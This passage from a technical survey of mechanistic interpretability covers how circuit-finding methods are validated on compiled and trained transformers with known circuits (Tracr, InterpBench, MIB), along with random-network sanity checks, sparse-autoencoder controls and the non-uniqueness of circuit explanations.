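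In *CodeCircuit*, the AUROC for predicting correctness labels from the graphs doesn't show what any feature means or whether a given edge is real. If someone shuffled the feature names within each layer, so that a feature for loop boundaries was labeled as one for string quotes, every node count, edge weight and hub score would stay the same, and so would every prediction. To test an edge, a researcher would have to suppress its source and check whether the target changes by the predicted amount.

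He and colleagues report an intervention on a model that had written `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1` in a binary search, an error that can make the loop run forever. They traced the error to a feature they interpret as a "greedy matching" heuristic. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line. They mention other successes from strengthening features, but give no success rate and no comparison with random features. Random vectors corrected up to 31% of errors in the experiments on type prediction, so this single repair could easily be due to chance.

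## Models built to run a known program, and how circuit-finding methods score on them

The attribution graphs from He and colleagues came from an ordinary trained model, so nobody could say which edges were real. Researchers who build a network to run a chosen program can check a circuit-finding method's output edge by edge.

### From a RASP program to weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. For the input `x a c x`, the built-in variable `tokens` holds x, a, c, x, and `indices` holds 0, 1, 2, 3.

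An elementwise instruction applies the same function at every position, as the feed-forward part of a transformer does. The instruction `select` compares all pairs of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. For each position, `aggregate` then averages a variable over the positions selected for it. Together, `select` and `aggregate` act as one attention head.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are x:

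```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

| Position | Token | `is_x` | Positions that `prevs` marks | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first turns the program into a graph, in which `tokens` feeds `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` feed `frac_prevs`. It can then list the values each variable can take, because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed. Next, it translates each operation separately. The `is_x` line becomes a feed-forward block that works as a lookup table, and the other two lines become an attention head. Tracr arranges these blocks in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, then writes out the weight matrices.

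Attention never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so the attention head can't completely ignore the unmarked positions. Tracr makes their weights negligible by giving each marked position a score of 1 and every other position a score of 0, then multiplying all the scores by 100. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so a marked position gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight of an unmarked one, and the head averages almost exactly over the marked positions.

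The finished network has two attention steps and two feed-forward steps, and its residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input tokens, their positions and a constant, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first feed-forward step computes `is_x`, the second attention step computes `frac_prevs`, and the remaining two steps do nothing. `is_x` is both a program fact and a model variable, stored in a known dimension.

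### Why compiled networks are too easy to read

Most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, and each variable has its own axis. Trained networks typically pack many features into overlapping directions. A method that reported every component with a nonzero output would get much of a Tracr circuit right, but it would be useless on a trained network, where nearly every component has a nonzero output. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled networks as a minimum bar for an interpretability tool.

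*Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability* tries to make its networks more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The network that computes a running fraction still works with 6 dimensions instead of 14. It keeps the dimensions for x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly separate and drops the ones for a, b and c, which the task doesn't need.

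The compressed network for a sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled network, where 1 would mean the same direction. The compiled network has a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one seems to store the target position as a single number. The compiler's labels were therefore no longer exact ground truth for the compressed network, even though its training had explicitly rewarded matching the compiled network layer by layer.

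### Training a network to follow the program

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from an ordinary network and trains it to respond to interventions as the program would. The researcher first assigns each program variable V to a component of the network. Training then takes a base input b and a source input s, copies V from the program's run on s into its run on b, and does the same with the assigned component in the network. The network is penalised if the two outputs differ:

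interchange loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss(program's output on b with V copied from s, network's output on b with V's component copied from s)

In the running-fraction program, let b be `x a c x` and s be `a a x x`. Copying `is_x` from s sets it to 0, 0, 1, 1, so the program outputs 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. The network must output the same four numbers when someone copies the component that is supposed to hold `is_x`.

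Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, found a gap in this method. It never intervenes on components that have no assigned variable, so those components can go on affecting the answer. They give the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 with one of its three components. Here is one way such a network could go wrong:

output = A + B + C, where A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x

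Only A belongs to the intended circuit. On the input 1, the three components hold 5, 1 and −1, which add up to the correct output, 5. Copying A from a run on 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is also correct, so the interchange loss is zero. But copying B from the run on 4 gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although B should not affect the output.

Their strict version adds a loss for the components outside the circuit:

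strictness loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss(correct output on b, network's output on b with an outside component copied from s)

This would penalise the 8 in the example, because the correct output for the input 1 is still 5. A third loss rewards correct answers without interventions. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until the models passed every interchange test on held-out inputs, for components inside and outside the circuit.

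### The InterpBench models

The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers. Eighty-five follow RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from an existing collection called TracrBench. The remaining transformer follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had described in GPT-2 Small. That circuit handles the sentences about two people that Makelov and colleagues also used. The main evaluation covers 16 of the RASP models, whose tasks include computing the running fraction of x, flagging spam keywords, removing consecutive duplicates and labelling emojis as positive or negative.

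Gupta and colleagues gave the networks up to four attention heads per layer, whereas Tracr usually produces one or two. The extra heads lie outside the circuit, so a circuit-finding method can wrongly include them.

They then checked whether the strictness loss had worked. In networks trained with the interchange loss alone, many outside components affected the output. With the strictness loss, copying a single outside component almost never changed an answer in 12 of the 16 models. The largest effect was in the running-fraction model, where copying one outside component changed 9% of outputs.

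The trained networks also resemble ordinary ones more closely than Tracr networks do. In the running-fraction task, their weight distribution was close to that of a normally trained network, while the Tracr network's differed greatly. Across five tasks, the effects of removing components that a circuit finder had rejected had a correlation of 0.80 with the effects in normally trained networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr networks.

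### How the circuit finders work

All the methods below compare an original input with an altered one. For example, altering `x a c x` to `a a c x` changes the right answer at the last position from 1/2 to 1/4.

ACDC (Automated Circuit DisCovery) tests the network's edges one at a time, working from the output back to the input. It replaces the value an edge carries with the value from the altered run. If the output barely changes, ACDC removes the edge and continues with the smaller network. It would keep the edge that carries `is_x` to the attention head, because replacing that value changes the answer.

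However, it could miss the edge that brings the positions to that head. The program needs the positions, but they are the same in both runs, so replacing one run's positions with the other's changes nothing. Gao and colleagues described this limitation for variable names in their Python circuits.

Subnetwork probing gives each component an adjustable switch between 0 and 1 and trains all the switches together by gradient descent. The training rewards switch settings that preserve the network's behaviour, and a penalty pushes as many switches as possible towards 0. An edge-level variant has one switch per edge instead.

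Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once, without replacing anything:

score of an edge = (what it carries on the altered input − what it carries on the original) × slope of the output measure with respect to that edge

This takes only a few passes through the network, while exact patching needs one per edge. But it assumes the slope stays constant over the whole change. The integrated-gradients version instead averages the slope over several points between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does for tokens.

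### Scores on sixteen known circuits

Gupta and colleagues scored these methods by edge-level AUROC, counting the edges of the built-in circuit as positives and all other possible connections from one component to a later one as negatives. ACDC and subnetwork probing don't produce a single ranking of the edges, so they varied ACDC's removal threshold and the strength of the probing penalty, then traced the ROC curve from the resulting circuits.

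ACDC did best overall. The table compares it with each of the other methods on the 16 models. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counting half:

| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
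| edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

Component-level probing scored worse than ACDC here, whereas an earlier evaluation, which mostly used circuits that people had found by hand, had rated the two about equal. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as reported if the method had kept the components at both ends. If a circuit runs from A to B to C and the method correctly keeps all three components, the scoring also counts a direct edge from A to C as reported, which is a false positive.

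Edge-level probing avoids this penalty, and ACDC's advantage over it is tiny, even though the p-value is 0.028. The paper names an unpaired test, but its p-values look like those of a paired one, which compares the methods model by model. With 16 models, the smallest p-value a two-sided signed-rank test can give is 2/2¹⁶, or 0.000031, and the paper reports exactly that for edge-level probing against plain attribution patching. ACDC may therefore beat edge-level probing by a small margin on most models, but with ten pairs of methods to compare, a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence even for that.

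Gupta and colleagues conclude from the last row that the integrated-gradients version is as good as ACDC on these tasks. A p-value of 0.099 from 16 models doesn't establish that they are equal, but the difference is small enough that speed may matter more when choosing between them. On one program, which checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except plain attribution patching beat ACDC.

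### Tiny gradients

Plain attribution patching may have done badly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They found very small gradients in the models and suggest that training to perfect scores was the cause. The gradient at the original input can then be close to zero even for a component whose full replacement would reverse the answer, as in the confident language models that Xu and colleagues tested.

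AUROC depends only on how the edges are ranked, so small gradients lower it only if the gradients shrink unevenly. That could happen if the attention heads that matter most are also the most saturated, or if the remaining gradients are so small that noise dominates them. The integrated-gradients version is less affected by saturation, which would explain why it did so much better on the same models.

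If this explanation is right, the ranking shows that plain attribution patching fails on saturated networks, and that its performance on other networks depends on how saturated they are. Training some of the models to 95% and rescoring the methods would test this.

### When an outside component seems to matter

Another possible artefact is that the circuits themselves depend on how researchers remove components. They can replace a component's activation with its activation on another input, with its average, or with zero (zero ablation). In most InterpBench models, removing a single component outside the circuit by either of the first two methods had almost no effect, but zero ablation sometimes had a large one. In a model that computes the fraction of opening brackets minus the fraction of closing ones, setting the median outside component to zero changed 75% of the outputs, and for at least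 one component it changed all of them.

The strictness loss allows a head outside the circuit to add a constant to the output. Suppose such a head always adds 0.3 and a later layer always subtracts 0.3. Copying the head's activation from another input changes nothing, because the head adds 0.3 on every input. Setting the activation to zero shifts the output by 0.3, well beyond the tolerance of 0.05 that Gupta and colleagues used for numerical answers. The head contributes to the output but carries no information about the input, so whether it belongs to the circuit is partly a matter of definition. A circuit finder based on zero ablation would report the head, and the benchmark would count that as an error. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's labels may not be entirely true, but they note that researchers widely consider zero ablation unreliable.

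I find another of their checks harder to dismiss. They replaced all the outside components at once with their averages, which should change nothing if those components are constant. In the running-fraction model, only 28.9% of the outputs stayed within 0.1 of the original and 84.1% within 0.25, although the right answers all lie between 0 and 1. A model that only has to copy its input kept 63.2% of its answers. Other models changed little, including two that kept all their answers.

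Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many components together can push a network into states it never normally reaches. This can happen only if the components outside the circuit vary with the input. The original strictness loss tested those components only one at a time, so it could miss small effects that add up, or a component that takes over when another changes. The label "outside the circuit" is therefore more reliable for single components than for all of them together. This could lower ACDC's score, because ACDC removes edges cumulatively and may correctly keep an edge that the labels exclude.

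Gupta and colleagues changed the training for the 69 models they added after the main evaluation. They intervened on a random half of the components outside the circuit at the same time, so that these components could not compensate for each other.

### A different ranking in MIB

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, mainly tests circuit finders on ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. It measures how much of the model's behaviour a reported circuit reproduces:

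faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m of an empty circuit) / (m of the full model − m of an empty circuit)

Here m measures how strongly the model's output favors the right answer over the answer that would be right for the altered input. The benchmark computes faithfulness for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and plots it against circuit size. The distance is the area between that curve and 1, so it is 0 when the circuits match the full model's m at every size.

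*MIB* also includes one network that its creators trained in the InterpBench manner, so they could calculate an edge-level AUROC for it. The distances below are for the task of completing sentences about two people:

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | Distance, GPT-2 Small | Distance, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
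| edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| with integrated gradients, over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| with integrated gradients, over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| component-level attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Plain attribution patching did about as well on this known circuit as one of the integrated-gradients versions, although it did poorly on the 16 InterpBench models. This supports the suspicion that its earlier failure depended on the particular networks, but one network isn't enough to overturn a result from 16. Small differences also mean little here, since random scores got 0.44 when they should get 0.5 on average.

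More surprisingly, exact edge patching ranked true edges below false ones in 72% of pairs on the known circuit, even though it measures the effect that attribution patching only estimates. *MIB* suggests that this slower method may have scored badly because it was run on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests each edge separately, so it can miss two edges that carry the same information, like the two numbers in `max(5, 5)`.

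The bottom row shows that a method can rank known edges well without finding faithful circuits. The information flow routes method doesn't intervene on the network, but reports an edge if the vector one component writes resembles the vector a later component reads. It ranked the known edges with an AUROC of 0.71, but its circuits in Qwen2.5 reproduced the behaviour barely better than random ones. The two measures come from different networks, so either the method works only on the small one or it finds real edges that aren't enough to do the task.

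In *MIB*, the version that uses integrated gradients over inputs has the highest average score across all tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports that entries did particularly well when they combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable contributions.

### Correcting attribution patching

Attribution patching would be more useful if it could indicate which of its own estimates are wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive such a warning from the next term of the Taylor expansion. Let M be the output measure as a function of an activation a, and let δ be the change that patching would make. The true effect is:

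M(a + δ) − M(a) = slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ² + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. For an activation with many dimensions, the curvature is a matrix, but one additional backward pass gives the second term without computing the whole matrix. Zhang and Wang add that term to the estimate and also use it to calculate a reliability score:

reliability score = size of the second term / size of the first term

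Despite its name, a high score means that the estimate is unreliable. The function M(a) = 1/a shows when the correction helps and when it does harm:

| Change in a | True effect | First term only | With the second term | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.2 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.16 | 0.2 |
| 1 to 3 | −0.67 | −2.00 | +2.00 | 2.0 |

The second term removes most of the error for the small change, but for the large one it overshoots so far that the estimate has the wrong sign. To fix this, Zhang and Wang split the change into several steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each. With five steps, the estimate for the large change is −0.60.

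They tested the correction against exact activation patching. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, two people | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two people | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, two people | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
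| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The five-step correction helps in every row, and the Pythia result is a real case of overshooting. On factual recall, though, the correction removes less than a tenth of the error in the two larger models. Integrated gradients with ten steps was about as accurate as the five-step correction where both could run, but would have taken around 25 GPU-days per task on the 8-billion-parameter model.

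Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component. Earlier fixes relied on properties of the component itself, such as how sharply a neuron's activation function bends. That local curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network, and correcting with it produced errors above 750%.

The reliability score takes little compute, but it is better for screening components than for deciding which ones have large errors. In Pythia 410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose relative error exceeded 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2 Small, the score flagged a head that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved the head up to 12th.

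These tests use exact patching of one component at a time as the reference answer, so even a perfect correction would reproduce the faults of exact patching, including its failure when components compensate for one another. *MIB* reports a score of 0.28 for exact edge patching, so estimating individual effects more accurately may not produce a more accurate circuit. The one-step correction might also fail in saturated networks, because the curvature at the starting point can be as close to zero as the slope.

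### Circuit finders that learn from known circuits

The methods so far analyse each network from scratch. With enough known circuits, a circuit-finding method could instead learn what circuit edges usually look like. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network to do this. It receives each edge's source activation and the message the edge carries, on both the original and the altered input, along with gradients. It passes information between connected edges, then predicts whether each edge belongs to the circuit.

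Passing information between edges should help because interventions interact. If two edges feed the same component and change its input by δ₁ and δ₂, then the effect of changing both differs from the sum of the separate effects by approximately:

δ₁ × curvature × δ₂

Scoring each edge independently ignores this term.

Tan and colleagues needed more labelled circuits than InterpBench offered, so they trained networks for 30 further RASP programs. Only 8 passed their check that the network reproduced the intended computation, which suggests that reliable ground truth is still hard to make. They chose the design and settings of their finder on 25 cases and tested it on 16 others:

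| Method | Median edge-level AUROC |
|---|---|
| learned finder | 0.946 |
| learned finder with no information passing between edges | 0.926 |
| PGExplainer, adapted to transformers | 0.950 |

The learned finder's accuracy evidently comes mostly from the features of individual edges, and the graph contributes modestly. PGExplainer, a tool originally built to explain graph neural networks, did equally well without seeing any labelled circuits. For each transformer, it trains a separate small network to choose edges that preserve the transformer's output. So learning from known circuits has not yet produced more accurate answers, though it could save time once the finder is trained. Tan and colleagues call the results preliminary and don't claim to have the strongest method.

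A finder trained on these networks might also learn to recognize signs of how they were built. The strictness loss discourages components outside the circuit from carrying anything that affects the answer, so an edge with a very small gradient, or with nearly the same message on both inputs, is probably outside the circuit. Ordinary training has no such loss. Testing the finder on networks with known circuits that were built differently would show how much it depends on this clue.

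### Explaining a circuit once it is found

A correct list of edges doesn't show what the components do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built AgenticInterpBench to test explanations of what components do. It labels the 163 components of 84 InterpBench circuits by tracing each component back to the RASP variable it implements. Each label has a short description and one of five tags. In the running-fraction network, for example, the feed-forward block that detects x is tagged "indicator" and the attention head that averages is tagged "aggregator".

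The agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it observes the activations, proposes a role, and writes and runs code for an intervention that could refute the proposal. Khan and colleagues tried four language models as the agent:

| Model | Correct tag | Description score | Correct task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
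| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Two language models graded the descriptions and the task summaries, and the lower grade counted. On a sample, their grades agreed well with those of human judges.

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. The benchmark has 43 attention components and 120 feed-forward ones. The tags "aggregator" (32) and "router" (11) add up to 43, and "mapper" (72), "combiner" (33) and "indicator" (15) add up to 120, so each tag apparently applies to only one type of component. If so, tagging every attention component as an aggregator and every feed-forward component as a mapper would be right 64% of the time without any experiment. Qwen3-Coder scored only three points higher, and its description score of 0.25 is probably a better measure of how well it identified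 what the components do.

The stronger models rarely proposed roles that their observations didn't support. More of their failures came later, when the proposed intervention didn't test the whole claim or the code crashed. Human raters judged GPT-5.4's tests the soundest, but nearly half of its code runs failed. Skipping the interventions lowered every model's share of correct tasks, by 1 to 14 percentage points.

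Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It identified the task 76.7% of the time, as often as their structured agent running on the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other 4 worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct task summary is therefore poor evidence that an agent has understood the circuit.

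## False positives from untrained networks and from explanations that fit equally well

A method's error rates on networks with known circuits don't determine how many of its reports about another network are true. That also depends on how many of the candidates are real. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A method checks 100 candidate variables, detects 90% of those the model uses, and wrongly reports 30% of the others:

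| | Candidates | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses it | 20 | 18 |
| The model doesn't use it | 80 | 24 |

More than half of the 42 reports are false, so precision is 43%. If the model used only 5 of the 100, the method would report an average of 4.5 real variables and 28.5 false ones, and precision would drop to 14%. Low base rates are likely in work on programs, because an analyser can supply thousands of facts and a model may use few of them.

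False positives have at least two general causes. A method can find structure in a network that has learned nothing, and several explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well.

### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain areas whose signals apparently predicted the photographs' emotional content. The analysis tested each small region separately without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

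*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT model with random weights. Some components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple probe classified the reviews better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but it can't be relied on to remove effects that are well above chance but no larger than those in other random networks.

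Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a prediction, went through a similar check years earlier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts how Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some maps still look plausible for a model with randomised weights. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so these maps can't be a good guide to it.

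The paper turns this check into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to many random copies, then computes:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 can be enough to get a result below the usual threshold of 0.05.

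With 100 random copies, the test changed the conclusions of some ordinary probing experiments. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test did not distinguish any layer from the random networks. For parts of speech, it distinguished only the middle layers from the random networks.

### What a random network can still contain

The random networks do well because much of the information is already in the input. A review that contains "terrible" is probably negative, and a random network still gives "terrible" its own vector. Averaging a review's vectors leaves a rough record of its words, which is enough for a probe to learn sentiment. This is probably also why a probe did so well on Hewitt and Liang's untrained network.

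Untrained networks can produce the same false positives on code. A transformer with random weights gives a quotation mark a different vector from a digit, and its attention heads carry some of that difference to later positions. A probe could use that difference to recognise a string argument, even though training did not put the information there.

If trained and random networks score the same, the score is no evidence of learning. The trained model may still use the information, since it may well infer types from quotation marks. If the trained network scores higher, training has made the label easier to read, but the model may not use it.

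The result also depends on what the researcher randomises. In another of the paper's experiments, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The random copies kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and this fell to about 38% by the last random layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the gap was clear in the last few. If the word vectors had also been random, researchers using this comparison would have attributed geographic information to the layers that the trained word vectors already contained.

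When a probe targets values computed at run time, testing it on a randomly initialized network complements Jin and Rinard's test, which changes what the commands mean. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that activations preserve the prompt even with random weights, so a probe that had learned to execute the program itself might also succeed on an untrained network. That success would reveal that the probe was computing the values rather than reading them from the network.

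Random networks can also supply the false-positive rate in the opening example. If a method reports 30 of 100 candidates in networks that have learned nothing, and networks with known variables show that it detects 90% of real ones, then 42 reports on a trained model imply a number of real variables R:

42 = 0.9R + 0.3(100 − R), so R = 20

This gives the researcher an estimate of how many reports are true, but not which ones. It also assumes that both rates hold for the trained model, which may contain more structure that could mislead the method.

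### Sparse autoencoders with nothing learned to find

SAEs have a similar problem, although they are trained without labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions. In one version, they redrew every weight at random while preserving the mean and variance of each weight matrix. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that repeats of the same token had unrelated vectors.

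A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens. In the larger models, the AUROC of these judgments was similar for trained and random transformers, while the negative control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random transformers was wider in the smallest models.

A possible explanation is that random layers preserve the sparse structure of text. Suppose an input vector x combines a few active features z, each with its own direction, a column of the matrix D. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives:

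Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The same few features are active afterwards, with new directions. Real layers are not purely linear, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this structure and may even strengthen it. An SAE trained on a random code model could therefore find a feature that is active on every `for`. "The keyword `for`" would describe that feature accurately, but it would be a false positive to conclude that the model had learned something about loops.

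Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained models from random ones, which was how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, while most features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The negative control also had a wide spread, though, so the measure is useful only together with good descriptions.

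Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find learned structure in trained models. They cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful concepts in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare as many words are. The running total in a loop may resemble the chess example, since no particular token marks its value. If so, random networks would be easier to tell from trained ones on run-time values than on syntax.

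Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They fixed parts of it at random values, or allowed its feature directions to move only slightly from random starting points, and compared it with a fully trained SAE:

| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| variance of the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
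| quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| making targeted edits to facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

At least the first row appears to come from the version whose directions could move, so its directions were only partly random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allows a vector of length 1 to have a learned part of length 0.6 at right angles to the random one. The versions with fully frozen parts are the stricter test, and Korznikov and colleagues report that they also remained competitive.

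Their other experiment used artificial activations whose true features were known. They made each activation by combining about 20 features from a set of 3,200, then trained four kinds of SAE on the activations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, every kind explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which permits a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible, but the other three recovered almost none. Each SAE had 3,200 features of its own, so most of those in the three weaker kinds probably matched no true feature.

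### Two circuits for one logic gate

Even when a network has learned its task and a method tests it causally, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, which works as a program if `x` is 0 or 1:

```
a = x
b = x
print(a | b)
```

The last line prints 1 if either variable is 1. Imagine a network that does the same with two units, A and B, and test each possible circuit by setting the units outside it to 0:

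| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 0, with A set to 1 | x = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits reproduce the network perfectly. Preferring small circuits rules out the one with both units but gives no reason to pick A alone over B alone, because the two units are interchangeable. Someone who found the circuit with only A, and removed A to disable the behaviour, would see no change.

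The interventions in the last two columns rule out every candidate except the circuit with both units, and data-flow analysis of the program would give the same circuit. Extra tests of this kind can only rule explanations out. But in a large network, where one component may back up another only on certain inputs, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

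### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is by using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computes exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different sequences of logic gates can do this, for example:

(p or q) and not (p and q)

(p and not q) or (q and not p)

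The network has two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in it that each computed the function perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each of their units as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network where each might run. They found 159 such mappings with perfect scores on interchange interventions, including at least one for each algorithm. Interchange interventions settle the example with A and B, but here they didn't single out one explanation.

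Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, possibly because each gate then had less spare capacity.

These counts probably overstate the problem for programs. Exclusive or has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A network that predicts a program's output must handle far more cases, and many more explanations would fail on at least one of them. But a richer task can still have more than one valid explanation. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, even though they searched only the last few small layers.

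Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts behaviour or helps to change it. Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket-counting circuit did well by that standard because it predicted new failures. Claiming that a model runs one particular algorithm also requires evidence that rules out the alternatives.

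### Maps that can fit any algorithm

In those searches, each variable of the algorithm had to correspond to particular units. Other studies first transform the activations, because a model may spread one variable over many units. An alignment map φ converts an activation h into new coordinates, the researcher replaces the coordinates assigned to a variable, and the inverse map converts the result back:

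new activation = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the variable's coordinates taken from another run)

Distributed alignment search, which Makelov and colleagues used to show that patching can activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use, restricts φ to linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted φ can map any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

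Two of the assumptions suggest how this is possible. Different inputs must produce different activations, so a flexible map can identify the network's input from its activations. The layers above must also be able to produce every output, so the map can select an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, just as a powerful probe can compute a label from a stored copy of the program.

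Flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised language models, even though these models can't do the task, which was to complete sentences about two people. The maps also succeeded on the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it either. A perfect interchange score therefore means little unless researchers also report how flexible the map was.

Keeping the map linear avoids this problem, but a linear map can miss a variable that the model stores in a non-linear form. Anand and colleagues found signs that code models store syntax this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. However, they found that the complexity needed for a perfect score fell as training progressed, which suggests fitting maps of equal complexity to trained and random networks. The comparison would show how much of the score depends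 on training, much as selectivity does for probes.

### How much circuits change with the data and the ablation

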